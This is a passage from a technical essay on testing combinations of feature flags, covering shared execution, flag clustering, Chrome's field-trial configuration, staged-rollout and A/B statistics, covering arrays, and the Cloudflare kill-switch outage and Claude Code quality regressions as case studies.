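| Elevator, a small academic program | 6 | 20 | 3.4 times |
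| Email, a small academic program | 9 | 40 | 3.4 times |
| QuEval, a test bench for database indexes | 20 | 680 | about 90 times |

Checkstyle is the most striking case, because running all of its more than 10^40 configurations takes only about twice as many instructions as running one. Most of its options switch separate checks on and off. QuEval is the exception, at 90 times the work, because many of its options select alternative index structures that share little code. That is still much less than 680 times the work.

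Interactions can involve more than two or three flags even when complexity is low. In Checkstyle, as many as 40 options interacted at once, mostly because of an optional cache. Meinicke (2019) reports in *Variational Debugging* that some interactions in WordPress involved 16 of the 50 plugins.

Interactions this large can still take little computation to explore if they produce few different values. Suppose 20 flags each add 1 to a counter when turned on. All 20 affect the counter, but it can only end up between 0 and 20, so the computer has to track 21 values. If the flags add 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on instead, every configuration gives a different total and the computer has to track 1,048,576 values. Meinicke used small test programs like these to compare analysis tools and found that none could handle the doubling version as the number of flags grew. The real programs rarely behaved that way,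 although part of QuEval did for some of its options.

These results are weaker evidence about large products than they may seem from the table. Meinicke and colleagues ran each program on a single input, which exercised only 7% of the lines in Prevayler and 16% in Jetty, so interactions in the remaining code would not appear. Three of the eight programs are academic examples of under 1,000 lines, designed to have many interactions. The researchers also counted any difference in execution as an interaction, even if it was harmless, so the results do not give a rate of faults.

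Shared execution also has practical limits. According to Wong and colleagues, the tool behind these measurements ran small and medium-sized programs 100 to 800 times slower than normal. Their replacement is 2 to 46 times faster. Both tools work only on Java, while even a single product such as Office uses several languages.

The same sharing can speed up tools that examine code without running it. In *Variability-Aware Static Analysis at Scale*, von Rhein, Liebig and colleagues found that checking every variant of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in one shared pass was faster than checking just two variants separately.

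### Testing separate clusters together

Teams that cannot use shared execution can still benefit if their flags interact only in small groups. The 593 dependencies in Office link the 612 flags into 146 clusters. The flags in a cluster are all connected, directly or through other flags, and no known dependency connects one cluster to another. More than half of the clusters, 79, are pairs. Another 35 are stars, in which one flag decides whether the program reads several others.

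Separate clusters save tests because a single run can test one setting of every cluster. Suppose A interacts only with B, C only with D, and E only with F. The six flags have 64 configurations, but four runs are enough to try all four settings of each pair:

| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | off | on | off | on |
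| 3 | on | off | on | off | on | off |
| 4 | on | on | on | on | on | on |

Adding a hundred more pairs to the table would not require any more runs. The 79 pairs in Office have about 4 × 10^47 joint configurations, but the same four runs would cover every setting of every pair.

A system with n on/off flags has 2^n configurations, but testing every setting of every cluster takes only 2^k runs, where k is the number of flags in the largest cluster. Smaller clusters repeat some of their settings across those runs. Fifty flags in ten clusters of five would need 32 runs instead of 2^50. A flag that interacts with no others is a cluster of one, and both its values can be tested in the same runs.

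The largest cluster therefore determines how many test runs are needed. In Office it contains 102 flags, which have about 5 × 10^30 settings, so this method alone would not make complete testing practical. However, the cluster is close to a star. In a perfect star, the program reads the outer flags only when the central flag is on. If the outer flags do not affect one another, three runs are enough: one with the centre off, one with everything on, and one with only the centre on. The actual cluster has a few connections between its outer flags, which would need extra runs.

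Ordinary combinatorial testing is more cautious. It assumes that any t options can interact, so testers must try every combination of t settings, as Reisner, Song and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Interaction Patterns in Configurable Software Systems*. A team that relies on clusters loses this protection for options in different clusters. In the four runs above, A and C always have the same value, so the runs would miss a fault that needs A on and C off. Putting the settings in a different order for each cluster would catch some but not all of these faults without adding runs.

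A missed dependency can also make a team badly underestimate the number of runs needed. Two clusters of ten flags each can be tested together in 1,024 runs if they are separate. If one flag in the first affects one in the second, they form a single cluster of 20, and testing all its settings takes 1,048,576 runs. A smaller problem is that when a run fails, the team has to work out which cluster caused it, because every cluster changes its setting from run to run. A crash in one cluster may also prevent the code behind another from running.

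Because the log method may miss many dependencies, Schröder and colleagues recommend testing two flags independently only if they never occur together in the logs. This stricter rule would be safer, but the average Office flag occurred together with hundreds of others. Most of the product's flags would probably end up in a single cluster, so clustering would no longer reduce testing by much.

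## What Chrome and other large projects test before release

Most large projects test only a few configurations before release and rely on staged rollouts to find the faults those tests miss. Chrome's developers, for example, run their browser tests only in the configuration they expect to launch, which means many flag combinations first run on users' computers.

### Chrome's flags from 2010 to 2015

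*Feature toggles* (Rahman, Querel and colleagues, 2016) studied how Chrome's developers used flags over 39 releases between 2010 and 2015, and examined the spreadsheet they kept for flag maintenance. Release flags should be removed soon after a feature is finished, but *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Dremann and Williams, 2019) reports that 53% of Chrome's lasted for more than ten releases. Chrome averaged one release every six or seven weeks in that period, so these flags lasted for more than a year.

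Before Chrome had flags, its developers usually worked in six-week iterations on a single release branch, according to *How the adoption of feature toggles correlates with branch merges and defects* (2020). That paper is mainly about open-source projects, where defects increased after developers adopted flags. Poor control of old flags may be the cause, but the evidence is only correlational.

Rahman and colleagues also analysed videos and blog posts by release engineers. Testing combinations of features was one of the six themes they found, so engineers already recognised the problem. Blog posts don't measure how often combinations failed, though. The Chrome figures are also more than ten years old, and Chromium now has thousands of flags.

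### One configuration per study

Chrome's developers try out new features in what they call studies. A study sets one or more flags, and sometimes numerical parameters, for groups of users. Chromium's *Field Trial Testing Configuration* describes a file that lists, for each study, the configuration most likely to launch. An entry might look like this, with an invented name:

```
"NewTabLayout": [{
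    "platforms": ["linux", "mac", "windows"],
    "experiments": [{
        "name": "Enabled",
        "enable_features": ["NewTabLayout"]
    }]
}]
```

Tests that start a whole browser read this file and turn on the new layout on all three platforms. So do performance tests and the web platform tests, which check how the browser handles web pages. If the file lists 100 studies and each turns on one flag, these tests run with all 100 flags on. That covers the "both on" setting for all 4,950 pairs of flags but none of the other three settings.

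The file format allows several configurations per study because the developers originally wanted their test machines to run more than one. They dropped the plan because they lacked machine capacity, and the leftover format "only caused confusion". Running even two configurations of the whole browser would have doubled the number of test runs and still left many combinations untested.

Unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, do not use the file. They presumably run with each flag at its default value unless a test changes it. This gives Chrome a second tested configuration of sorts, but a unit test rarely runs enough code to involve two flags from distant parts of the codebase.

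By default, the file also has no effect on the Google Chrome that most people download. It applies to developers' builds of Chromium and to Chrome for Testing, a separate version of the browser. A tester can make ordinary Chrome use the file with a command-line switch, except on Android, where including the file would make the program too big.

Ordinary copies of Chrome use a system called Finch, which periodically fetches a file from Google's servers that can turn features on or off (Chrome, 2025). Automatic checks keep the flags in the test file consistent with the settings on the server, but they cannot ensure that every user runs the tested combination. Suppose there are 100 studies, each of which turns one flag on for a random 10% of users. A typical user has 10 flags on and 90 off, which makes 45 pairs with both on, 4,005 with both off and 900 with one on and one off. The launch configuration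 covers the 45 pairs, and a run with everything off would cover the 4,005. Neither covers the other 900, which are 18% of the user's pairs.

### Turning a launched feature off

Some flags no longer have two working values. Chromium has three flags for a new certificate-management page, which has already launched. Developers are removing the old code, and they warn in a source code comment that "attempting to run Chrome with the features disabled will likely break". The three flags still count as eight configurations, although the developers may expect only one to work. A tester who turned off all of Chromium's flags would likely cause this failure, which the developers already know about.

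In other cases, developers keep the off value because they may need it in an emergency. Under Chromium's guidelines on flags, if a change could affect performance or memory, developers should run an A/B experiment, which compares users who have the change with users who don't. Web platform changes are generally exempt, because web developers expect a given version of Chrome to behave the same for everyone. Most other changes need at least a flag that is on by default and that Google can turn off remotely.

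Such a kill switch is useful, but it also creates new flag combinations. If Google turns off one feature in a browser with 100 other flags, it changes 100 pairs of values, and the old code may never have run alongside some of the newer features.

A kill switch also does not reach every browser. Some companies block Finch on their employees' computers, so those browsers keep their built-in defaults. If Google uses Finch to turn off a feature that is on by default, those employees still have it. For risky changes, Chrome's developers therefore leave the feature off by default and turn it on through Finch, so a browser that does not receive the instruction keeps the old behaviour. They did this with a change to how Chrome reads the code for drop-down menus, which might have broken existing sites. Once a feature has reached everyone and seems safe, they turn it on by default and end the Finch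 setting.

Companies that block Finch then get the feature for the first time, along with the other defaults in their version. If a million users have received the feature through Finch without problems, that is good evidence that it works, but weaker evidence that it works with those defaults.

### Common shortcuts and what they miss

Each pair of on/off flags has four joint settings, and a single configuration covers one of the four for every pair, so it is easy to calculate what share of all pairs of values a testing plan covers. The percentages below are exact for any program with three or more on/off flags and no rules restricting how they can be combined.

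| Configurations tested | Runs for n flags | Pairs of values covered | Pairs of values missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All off | 1 | 25% | Any with a flag on |
| All on | 1 | 25% | Any with a flag off |
| All off and all on | 2 | 50% | One flag on, the other off |
| Each flag on alone | n | 75% | Both flags on |
| Each flag on alone, and all on | n + 1 | 100% | None |

Testing with all flags off and then all on would miss the white screen that appears when DARK_MODE is on and NEW_DESIGN is off. Turning on one flag at a time would catch that but miss the leak that occurs when a mail system has both encryption and forwarding on. Adding an all-on run to the single-flag tests covers every pair of settings, but still misses three-flag combinations in which exactly two flags are on. Kubernetes has 155 flags, so this approach would take 156 runs, while pairwise testing would cover the same pairs in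 far fewer.

Turning on every flag may not turn on every feature. Chromium has a flag for a new way of accessing user data on ChromeOS and another flag that is the kill switch for it. With both on, the kill switch presumably disables the new feature, so the all-on test would not test it. Another Chromium flag stops old-style Chrome apps from launching when it is on. Hodgson warns that testing with all flags on makes sense only if "on" always means the new behaviour and "off" the old one.

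Even when a team follows that convention, the all-on configuration may be one that no customer has. The consultancy Thoughtworks recommends turning each new flag on in every test environment while leaving it off in the live product until the team has approved the feature. Developers then notice early if two unfinished features conflict. Customers have those features off, so the team also needs to test with them off.

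Hodgson considers it most important to test the configuration that the team expects to go live, which is the current live settings plus any flags the team is about to turn on. He also recommends testing a fall-back configuration with those new flags off. Suppose a program has 155 flags and the team is about to turn on five. Testing both configurations covers one combination of values for each of the 11,175 pairs of unchanged flags. It covers two combinations for each of the 750 pairs of one unchanged flag and one new flag, and for each of the 10 pairs of new flags. That is 11,175 + 1,500 + 20 = 12,695 of the 47,740 possible combinations, or about 27%.

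Most of the untested pairs will not occur in the live product, so this low percentage is not a strong objection. If everyone has the same settings and the team turns on only one flag, the two runs cover everything the release can produce. Hodgson says that most releases change no more than one flag. The shortcut is less reliable when the team rolls out all five flags separately, because users can then have any of 32 combinations and the team has tested only two. It has tested the new flags all on and all off, but never one on with another off.

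### What engineers say about combinations

Testing only what is about to go live seems normal elsewhere too. Meinicke, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Differences and Commonalities between Feature Flags and Configuration Options*, interviewed nine people with long experience of flags. Six worked at three large software companies. The others were a consultant, a developer of a commercial flag service and an engineer at a nonprofit.

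Most of the interviewees' organisations run automated tests on each configuration before deploying it, but none tries to check every possible configuration. Nearly all the interviewees thought dependencies between flags were rare and saw most features behind flags as independent, but most had at least one story about flags interacting. One engineer found it very hard to work out which combinations needed testing.

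None of the nine interviewees had heard of combinatorial testing, and they were surprised at how few configurations it needs. Some of the gap between research and practice may therefore come from a lack of information, although several interviewees also thought that testing the whole range of configurations would take too many resources.

Their belief that interactions are rare is useful evidence, but they mostly see the configurations they deploy. They would not notice a fault in any other configuration until somebody turned that configuration on. There were also only nine of them, and the researchers found them partly through their own contacts and through blog posts about flags.

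Although the rule is to test before deployment, the interviewees said that teams often change settings without testing the new configuration. In an emergency, they may switch quickly to an untested one, for instance to turn off a feature that is crashing the whole system. Some interviewees had discussed a system that would allow only tested configurations in an emergency, but nobody had built it. Such a system would be safer only if the team had already tested turning off each feature with the current versions of everything else. Otherwise, it might block the change needed to stop a crash.

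Testing only the configurations customers receive can work well when the developers control every setting. Meinicke and colleagues give the example of HP, whose printer software has more than 2,000 on/off flags. HP sells only about 100 different printers, so it can test the configuration for each one before release. Chrome's developers have less control, since anyone can open a settings page and turn on experimental features.

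A/B tests also create more configurations than a team may realise. If a team runs ten tests at once, each with an old and a new version, and assigns users to each test independently, users can have any of 1,024 configurations. If the team checks each new version only once before deployment, more than a thousand of these configurations remain untested.

### Why small rollouts miss combinations

A staged rollout can find faults that pre-release tests miss, but it is much better at finding faults in one flag than in a combination, because few users have the combination. If a team turns on flags A and B for independent 1% shares of a million users, about 10,000 users have each flag and about 100 have both. With a third independent flag at 1%, about one user has all three.

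If a team turns on each of k flags for an independently chosen share p of N users, N × p^k users have all k flags on.

| Share of users for each flag | Users with a given flag | Users with two given flags | Users with three given flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 2,500 | 125 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 250,000 | 125,000 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

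Between the top and bottom rows, the number of people with A grows by a factor of 100, the number with A and B by 10,000, and the number with all three by a million. A rollout that seems cautious for each flag can therefore expose people to a combination suddenly.

Suppose a product has a million users, and flags A and B together cause a failure for one in 1,000 of the users who have both. If each flag is turned on independently for 1% of users, about 100 people have both. The expected number of failures is then 0.1, and the chance that nobody has one is 0.999^100, or about 90%. If A alone had a fault this common, about 10 of its first 10,000 users would have been affected. At full rollout, the combined fault affects about 1,000 people.

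The team needs about 3,000 people with the faulty combination to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. That requires turning on each flag for about 5.5% of users if two flags are involved, 14% if three are, and 56% if ten are. Even then, the team may see only one or two failures and not know that a combination caused them. To find the cause, it needs a record of which flags each user had on. Chrome lists these in coded form on its version page, and users can send the list to the developers when they report a fault.

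If the team turns A on for everyone before starting on B, all of the first 10,000 people with B also have A. A fault that affects one in 1,000 of them would cause about 10 failures at the first stage, just as a fault in B alone would. Rolling out flags one at a time gives the team a hundred times as many people with both, but it takes longer. It also leaves nobody with B on and A off, so the team would learn nothing about that combination until it had to turn A off in an emergency.

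Hodgson suggests choosing the 1% of users by dividing each user's ID number by a fixed number and using the remainder. If every flag uses the same rule, the same 10,000 people will get every new feature at once. A fault in any group of new flags would then show up early, but the team could not tell which flags were responsible. Choosing users separately for each flag makes the effects easier to tell apart, but leaves few people with any particular combination.

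### Experiments that run at the same time

Analysts at Microsoft and other companies that run many A/B tests at once have published checks of overlapping tests and found few interactions, which makes a good case for worrying less about untested flag combinations. These checks cover real products and large numbers of users, so in some ways they are better evidence than code searches or interviews.

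To check whether two tests interact, an analyst sorts users into four groups by which version they had in each test, then applies the formula for I. Results contain noise, so the analyst also has to judge whether I differs from zero by more than chance would explain. With 200 tests there are 19,900 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about 995 of them would seem to interact even if none did. Only a clear excess over that number would be evidence of real interactions.

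An interaction is also harder to measure than the effect of a single change. Suppose there are N users, split evenly, and the measurement varies between users with variance σ². The effect of A is the difference between the averages of two halves, which has a variance of

σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N.

The formula for I combines the averages of four quarters, so its variance is

4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N.

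A team needs four times as many users to measure an interaction as precisely as it measures the effect of one change. A test just large enough to detect a 1% increase in sales is too small to reliably detect an interaction of the same size. When analysts find no interaction, there may be none, or it may be too small for the test to detect.

This matters little to a product manager who wants to know whether A increases sales. If A's effect is nearly the same with and without B, the manager can trust the result even though the two tests overlapped. The published checks mainly test whether this condition holds, and they give good reason to let most tests overlap.

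They are much weaker evidence that combinations are free of rare faults. Take a million users in four equal groups, with a normal failure rate of 1%, and suppose that A and B together cause one extra failure per 10,000 users. The group with both would have about 2,525 failures instead of 2,500. Chance alone typically changes the count in each group by about 50, and the result of the formula by about 100, so the analyst could not detect 25 extra failures. After a full launch, the fault would affect about 100 people. That might be acceptable if a page loads slowly, but not if private messages go to strangers. A leak might not affect sales or crashes at all, and then the analyst would miss it however many users were in the experiment.

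The tests in these checks are also a favourable sample. Developers have usually tried the features first, and they avoid running two tests together if they expect a clash. If a combination crashes badly, somebody may stop one of the tests before it has collected enough data to include. The checks cannot detect an interaction with a flag that has the same value for everyone, because there is no comparison group.

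### Keeping experiments apart

Teams can prevent two tests from overlapping by putting them in the same experiment layer, a group of tests in which each user can take part in at most one. In the usual example, one test makes a page's text blue and another makes its background blue. Each change may look fine alone, but a user who gets both can't read the page.

In a typical design, the software combines each user's ID with the layer's name and scrambles the result into a number from 0 to 999. One test in the layer might take users numbered 0 to 499 and another those numbered 500 to 999. Each user gets an unrelated number in every other layer, so tests in different layers still overlap at random.

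Tests in the same layer split the users between them, so each test has fewer. Suppose a product has a million users and the team wants to run ten tests. If all ten overlap, each can compare 500,000 users on the new version with 500,000 on the old one. If all ten are in one layer, each test has only 100,000 users, or 50,000 in each group. The variance of the result is then ten times as large, and the margin of error about 3.2 times as large. If new users arrive at a steady rate, a test that would take two weeks with all the users takes 20 weeks to reach the same precision. Running the ten tests one after another, each with all the users, would also take 20 weeks.

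Most teams can compromise by separating only the tests that seem likely to clash. With 12 tests in three layers of four, each test gets a quarter of the users. The layers keep 18 of the 66 pairs of tests apart and let the other 48 overlap. For each overlapping pair, about 62,500 of the million users take part in both tests, and about 15,600 get both new versions. This works only if the team correctly guesses which tests will clash. It can easily spot two tests that change the same page, but it may not notice that two tests use up the same memory and may put them in different layers.

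Layers also only postpone some problems. If A and B are in the same layer, both do well, and the team launches both, everyone gets a combination that no user had during the tests. To avoid this, the team can launch A first and then roll out B in stages, so that 10,000 people have both when B reaches 1% of users. It can also run one test with four groups, which measures the interaction directly but gives a quarter of the users in the test the combination that the layer was meant to prevent.

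## How an untested combination fails: two incidents

Companies rarely publish enough about a failure for outsiders to see which settings combined to cause it. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, did so after an outage in December 2025, as did Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, after its coding agent got worse in the spring of 2026. Outsiders cannot check every detail of these accounts, which come from the companies at fault, but both companies admit to mistakes that their own tests did not catch.

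### Cloudflare's kill switch

Cloudflare's servers sit between a website and its visitors and check each request against lists of rules, called rulesets. Each rule has a filter, which picks out certain requests, and an action, such as "block", "log" or "skip". Another action, "execute", runs a second ruleset. Cloudflare's engineers used an "execute" rule to test new rules internally before releasing them to customers.

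On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare's engineers were enlarging the buffer that holds each request for inspection, to protect customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability. Their internal testing tool could not handle the new size, so they used a kill switch to turn these test rules off. A kill switch is an emergency flag of the kind that Hodgson's table lists under ops. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers had used this switch several times before and followed the standard procedure for it, but they had never applied it to a rule whose action was "execute".

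The switch worked, and the program skipped the second ruleset. Then, while processing the overall results, the program reached three lines that look like this in simplified form:

```
if outcome.action == "execute" then
    outcome.execute.results = findResults(outcome.execute.index)
end
```

Here `outcome` is the program's record of what happened to the rule. If the action is "execute", the middle line stores the second ruleset's results in a record inside it, `outcome.execute`. The program had skipped the rule, so that inner record did not exist. Lua, the language of this code, raises an error when a program tries to access the contents of a record that does not exist, so the visitor got an error page.

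| Kill switch | Rule's action | Does the smaller record exist? | Does the middle line run? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Block, log or skip | No | No | Works |
| On | Block, log or skip | No | No | Works |
| Off | Execute | Yes | Yes | Works |
| On | Execute | No | Yes | Error |

The failure came from a broken assumption about shared state, meaning data that several parts of a program use. The middle line relies on an "execute" rule always having its smaller record, which is true only if nothing skips the rule. The error had been in the code for many years. Earlier successes with the kill switch were good evidence only that it worked on other kinds of rule. In Knight Capital's 2012 trading disaster, the firm had reused an old flag for a new purpose, whereas Cloudflare's switch had kept its original meaning.

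The error affected only customers whose sites ran on Cloudflare's older proxy, FL1, and used its Managed Ruleset. These customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic, and nearly every request to their sites failed for about 25 minutes. The error required the kill switch on the "execute" rule, the older proxy and the managed ruleset together, so only one of the eight possible combinations of these conditions caused it.

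Testing each condition alone would have found nothing, and testing every pair might not have been enough. Four runs, one with none of the conditions and three with two each, cover every setting of every pair, but they would have missed the fault because none combines all three conditions. An engineer who already suspected the kill switch could have found the fault with a single test on the right kind of site, so the difficulty was knowing which test to run.

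The same switch caused no error on Cloudflare's newer proxy, which is written in Rust, a language with stricter checks. Cloudflare says such languages prevent this type of mistake, which is true up to a point. Rust makes programmers handle the possibility that a value is missing, but they can handle it by stopping the program. In a 2026 follow-up, Cloudflare reports that Rust code failed in a similar way in another outage, two and a half weeks before this one.

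A simple guard would have prevented the December error in either language:

```
if outcome.action == "execute" and outcome.execute then
```

With this line, the program stores the results only if there is somewhere to put them. A programmer could write it without having thought of the kill switch, which makes such checks attractive when there are too many combinations to test. They can also hide problems. Skipping test rules does no harm, but if the missing results came from rules that block attacks, continuing without them could let an attack through.

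The Surfing Complexity blog post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) defends kill switches but points out that every reliability feature adds complexity and can fail in new ways. The defense seems right, since Cloudflare's engineers had already used this kill switch to limit earlier incidents.

### Claude Code's lost reasoning

Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and edits software. Claude writes out its reasoning before it acts, and the program normally keeps this text in the conversation history so that Claude can later see why it made a change. The program sends the history with every request. Anthropic's servers save work by keeping a processed copy, or cache, of the earlier part and processing only what is new.

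The servers discard this cached copy after a period without activity, so when a user returns after more than an hour, the servers have to process the entire history again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* gives the extreme case of a history of 900,000 tokens (pieces of words), which would use up a significant part of a customer's allowance in one message. Anthropic's developers decided to clear the old reasoning when the user returned, since the cached copy was already gone.

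Anthropic shipped the change on 26 March 2026. It was meant to clear earlier reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but Claude Code then cleared it on every later turn. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the fault to a setting, `keep:1`, that Claude Code kept sending with each request. The manual for this setting, *Context editing*, explains that when a user's message starts a new turn, a value of 1 removes the reasoning from every earlier turn.

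Suppose a programmer completes 40 turns, goes to lunch and comes back.

| Turn | Reasoning since lunch that Claude should have | Reasoning since lunch that Claude has |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | None yet | None |
| 42 | Turn 41 | None |
| 43 | Turns 41 and 42 | None |
| 50 | Turns 41 to 49 | None |

Claude could still see its edits but not the reasons for them. Users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. A message sent while Claude was using a tool also started a new turn, so Claude lost the reasoning for its current task. Clearing text also invalidates the cache from that point on, so requests used more of each customer's allowance. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about reaching usage limits too fast.

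The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which is a rare state. An automated test that finishes in minutes never reaches that state unless its author fakes the clock. Even then, the test would have had to run for at least one turn after turn 41 to catch the bug, because the program behaves as its designers intended on turn 41, the first turn after the idle period.

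A state that is rare in testing may be common in use. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, had 11 such idle sessions open when the report came out and estimated spending more time in old sessions than in new ones. On the forum Hacker News, the user 6keZbCECT2uB also described leaving sessions for hours or days and expecting to resume them with everything intact. These accounts show that the developers' "corner case" was routine for some customers, though two users who comment publicly are not a representative sample. Boris Cherny, of the Claude Code team, replied on Hacker News that the team had also tried dropping old messages and old tool results, and that dropping reasoning had worked best.

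### Masking

Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because of two unrelated experiments. One, run only inside the company, involved message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so developers who tried to reproduce the complaints often could not. Anthropic does not explain how the display change suppressed the bug.

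This is masking, where one setting hides a failure that another causes, so a test passes when it should fail. The bug appeared only without the display change, so a tester who turned on every new feature would have been less likely to find it than one who left the display alone.

Masking makes it easy to blame the wrong change. If Anthropic had withdrawn the display experiment in early April, the forgetfulness would have spread to many more sessions that same day, and the withdrawal would have looked like the cause. The experiment protected some users from the bug while it ran, but it probably prolonged the problem for everyone else.

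One of Anthropic's remedies is to have more staff use the exact public version. That should help with experiments that run only inside the company. It would not have solved the display problem, because according to the report, developers missed the bug even when they tested public versions. They needed to test the settings of the customers who were complaining.

A display setting can mislead outsiders too. In early April, Cherny, posting as bcherny, replied to a user whose analysis of saved sessions had found that the depth of Claude's reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February. Cherny pointed out that a recent "UI-only change" kept reasoning off the screen and out of the saved files, so the analysis may have counted hidden reasoning as missing. Anthropic has not said whether this was the same display change that suppressed the bug.

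Researchers who study combinations of settings use "masking" more broadly, for anything that stops a test from exercising the combinations it is supposed to cover. Sabanci University's *Combinatorial Interaction Testing* gives the example of a program that crashes soon after it starts, so the later code never runs. In *Moving Forward with Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Yilmaz, Fouché and colleagues add an example that involves no fault, where a help option prints a menu and ends the program. A single test of Kubernetes nominally covers 11,935 pairs of values, but if the program stops at once, the test may have exercised almost none of them. A team that still counts them all as tested will have what the Sabanci researchers call "false confidence".

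Yılmaz, Dumlu and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing masking effects in combinatorial interaction testing*, found masking in two widely used open-source systems. They look for tests that a failure may have cut short, guess which settings caused the failure, and test the missed combinations in new runs without those settings. This method requires an observed failure. The display experiment produced no failed test, so its form of masking is harder to correct.

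### A prompt line that passed its tests

On 16 April, Anthropic made another change to Claude Code, because its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write at length. The developers added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's request. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality.

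While investigating the complaints, the developers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. In one evaluation, the length limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. The developers removed the limit on 20 April. Anthropic says that it hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", which would mean that changes that had each seemed acceptable did harm together.

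The published result does not establish that. Removing one component and repeating the evaluation is an ablation, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends it for finding out what a component contributes while everything else stays fixed. To detect an interaction, a team also has to test the component without the other changes. These invented success rates show why:

| Prompt | If the changes interact | If they do not |
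|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 80% |
| Length limit only | 80% | 77% |
| Other changes only | 80% | 80% |
| Both | 77% | 77% |

The ablation compares the bottom two rows and shows a three-point drop in both cases. By the formula for I, the interaction is 77 − 80 − 80 + 80 = −3 points in the first case and 77 − 77 − 80 + 80 = 0 in the second. Anthropic may have run the other comparisons without publishing them. But the first round of tests could also have missed the drop because it covered too few kinds of task, in which case the line was harmful all along. The evidence for an interaction is much weaker here than in the Cloudflare case, where the code demonstrates it.

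Prompts can have configurations too. *Arbiter* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions in coding agents, found that Google's Gemini CLI assembles its prompt at run time, using feature flags to select sections. The study analysed a 245-line version with as many sections on as possible. This all-on test has the same weakness as the others.

### Crashes and slow declines

Automated alerts led Cloudflare's engineers to declare an incident three minutes after the failures began. Claude Code's problems lasted for days or weeks. One of them came from a third change, on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long pauses made the program seem frozen. Anthropic deliberately traded some quality for speed, and later decided that this was the wrong choice.

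| Change | In effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch on an "execute" rule | 5 December 2025 | 25 minutes |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | 34 days |
| Reasoning cleared on every turn | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | 15 days |
| Length limit in the prompt | 16 to 20 April 2026 | 4 days |

Only the first two of the three Claude Code changes were in effect together, for 12 days, although InfoQ described all three as overlapping in its headline. Because the three changes affected different groups of users at different times, the complaints looked like a vague general decline, and Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in feedback. The length limit lasted only four days, probably because the developers were already looking for causes.

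A small decline in success rate takes far more evidence to detect than a complete website outage, which a handful of failed requests can reveal. Suppose a programmer's tasks succeed 70% of the time before a change and 67% after it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% threshold, the programmer would need records of about 3,800 tasks from each period. Collecting about 7,600 in total would take more than a year at 20 tasks a day. Anthropic has enough users to collect that many quickly, but it cannot easily tell which tasks succeeded.

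Benchmarks do record success, but their scores are noisy. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at a standard set of programming tasks. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points even at the model's least random setting. If Anthropic's evaluation had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, Anthropic would need about four full runs with the length limit and four without it for the same 80% chance of detecting a three-point drop. Detecting an interaction of that size would take about eight runs of each of the four prompts in the table above, or 32 runs in total instead of 8.

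Some silent failures are easier to detect because they raise costs, which are simpler to monitor than code quality. Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), of the software company LiteLLM, describe a failure in July 2026 that occurred only when Claude Code was used with two particular versions of LiteLLM's proxy and one of Amazon's interfaces for AI models. Claude's answers were still correct, but the cache mostly stopped working, and the customers who reported the fault were spending two to three times as much per day as before. LiteLLM says the whole incident lasted less than a week.

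### Which of these settings were flags

Only some of the settings in these incidents were feature flags. Cloudflare calls the kill switch a "control flag" in its follow-up, and it fits the definition of a feature flag. The rule's action, the proxy version and the managed ruleset were other kinds of setting. At Anthropic, the two experiments probably ran behind flags, though the company does not say so in its report. The clearing of old reasoning was an ordinary code change, the default amount of reasoning was a setting with several levels, and the length limit was a sentence of English.

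Claude Code fetches feature flags while it runs. In November 2026, Anthropic let users turn off this fetching so that every flag keeps its built-in default. That makes it easier to repeat a test under the same conditions, but turning off fetching in April would not have removed the length limit if it was part of the shipped prompt.

The reasoning bug never appears without idle time, which a tester who listed only flags would have left out. Yilmaz and colleagues define an input as anything that affects a program's behaviour and that a tester can control. By that definition, the tester can list idle time alongside the flags, as either less than an hour or more than an hour.

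## Covering every pair or triple of flags with few tests

The four runs that covered every pair of conditions in the Cloudflare example form a covering array, a list of configurations that includes every t-way combination at least once. The number t is the array's strength, and pairwise testing uses an array of strength 2. If no rule forbids any combination, only 11 tests cover every pair of values for the 155 Kubernetes flags, and 16 cover every pair for the 4,824 Chromium flags.

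Lei, Kacker and colleagues, in *IPOG*, print the same four-run array for any three on/off settings:

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Three flags form three pairs, and each pair has four settings, which makes twelve pairs of values. The next table lists the test that contains each one.

| Pair | Both off | Only the later letter on | Only the earlier letter on | Both on |
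|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
| A and C | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 4 | Test 3 |
| B and C | Test 1 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 2 |

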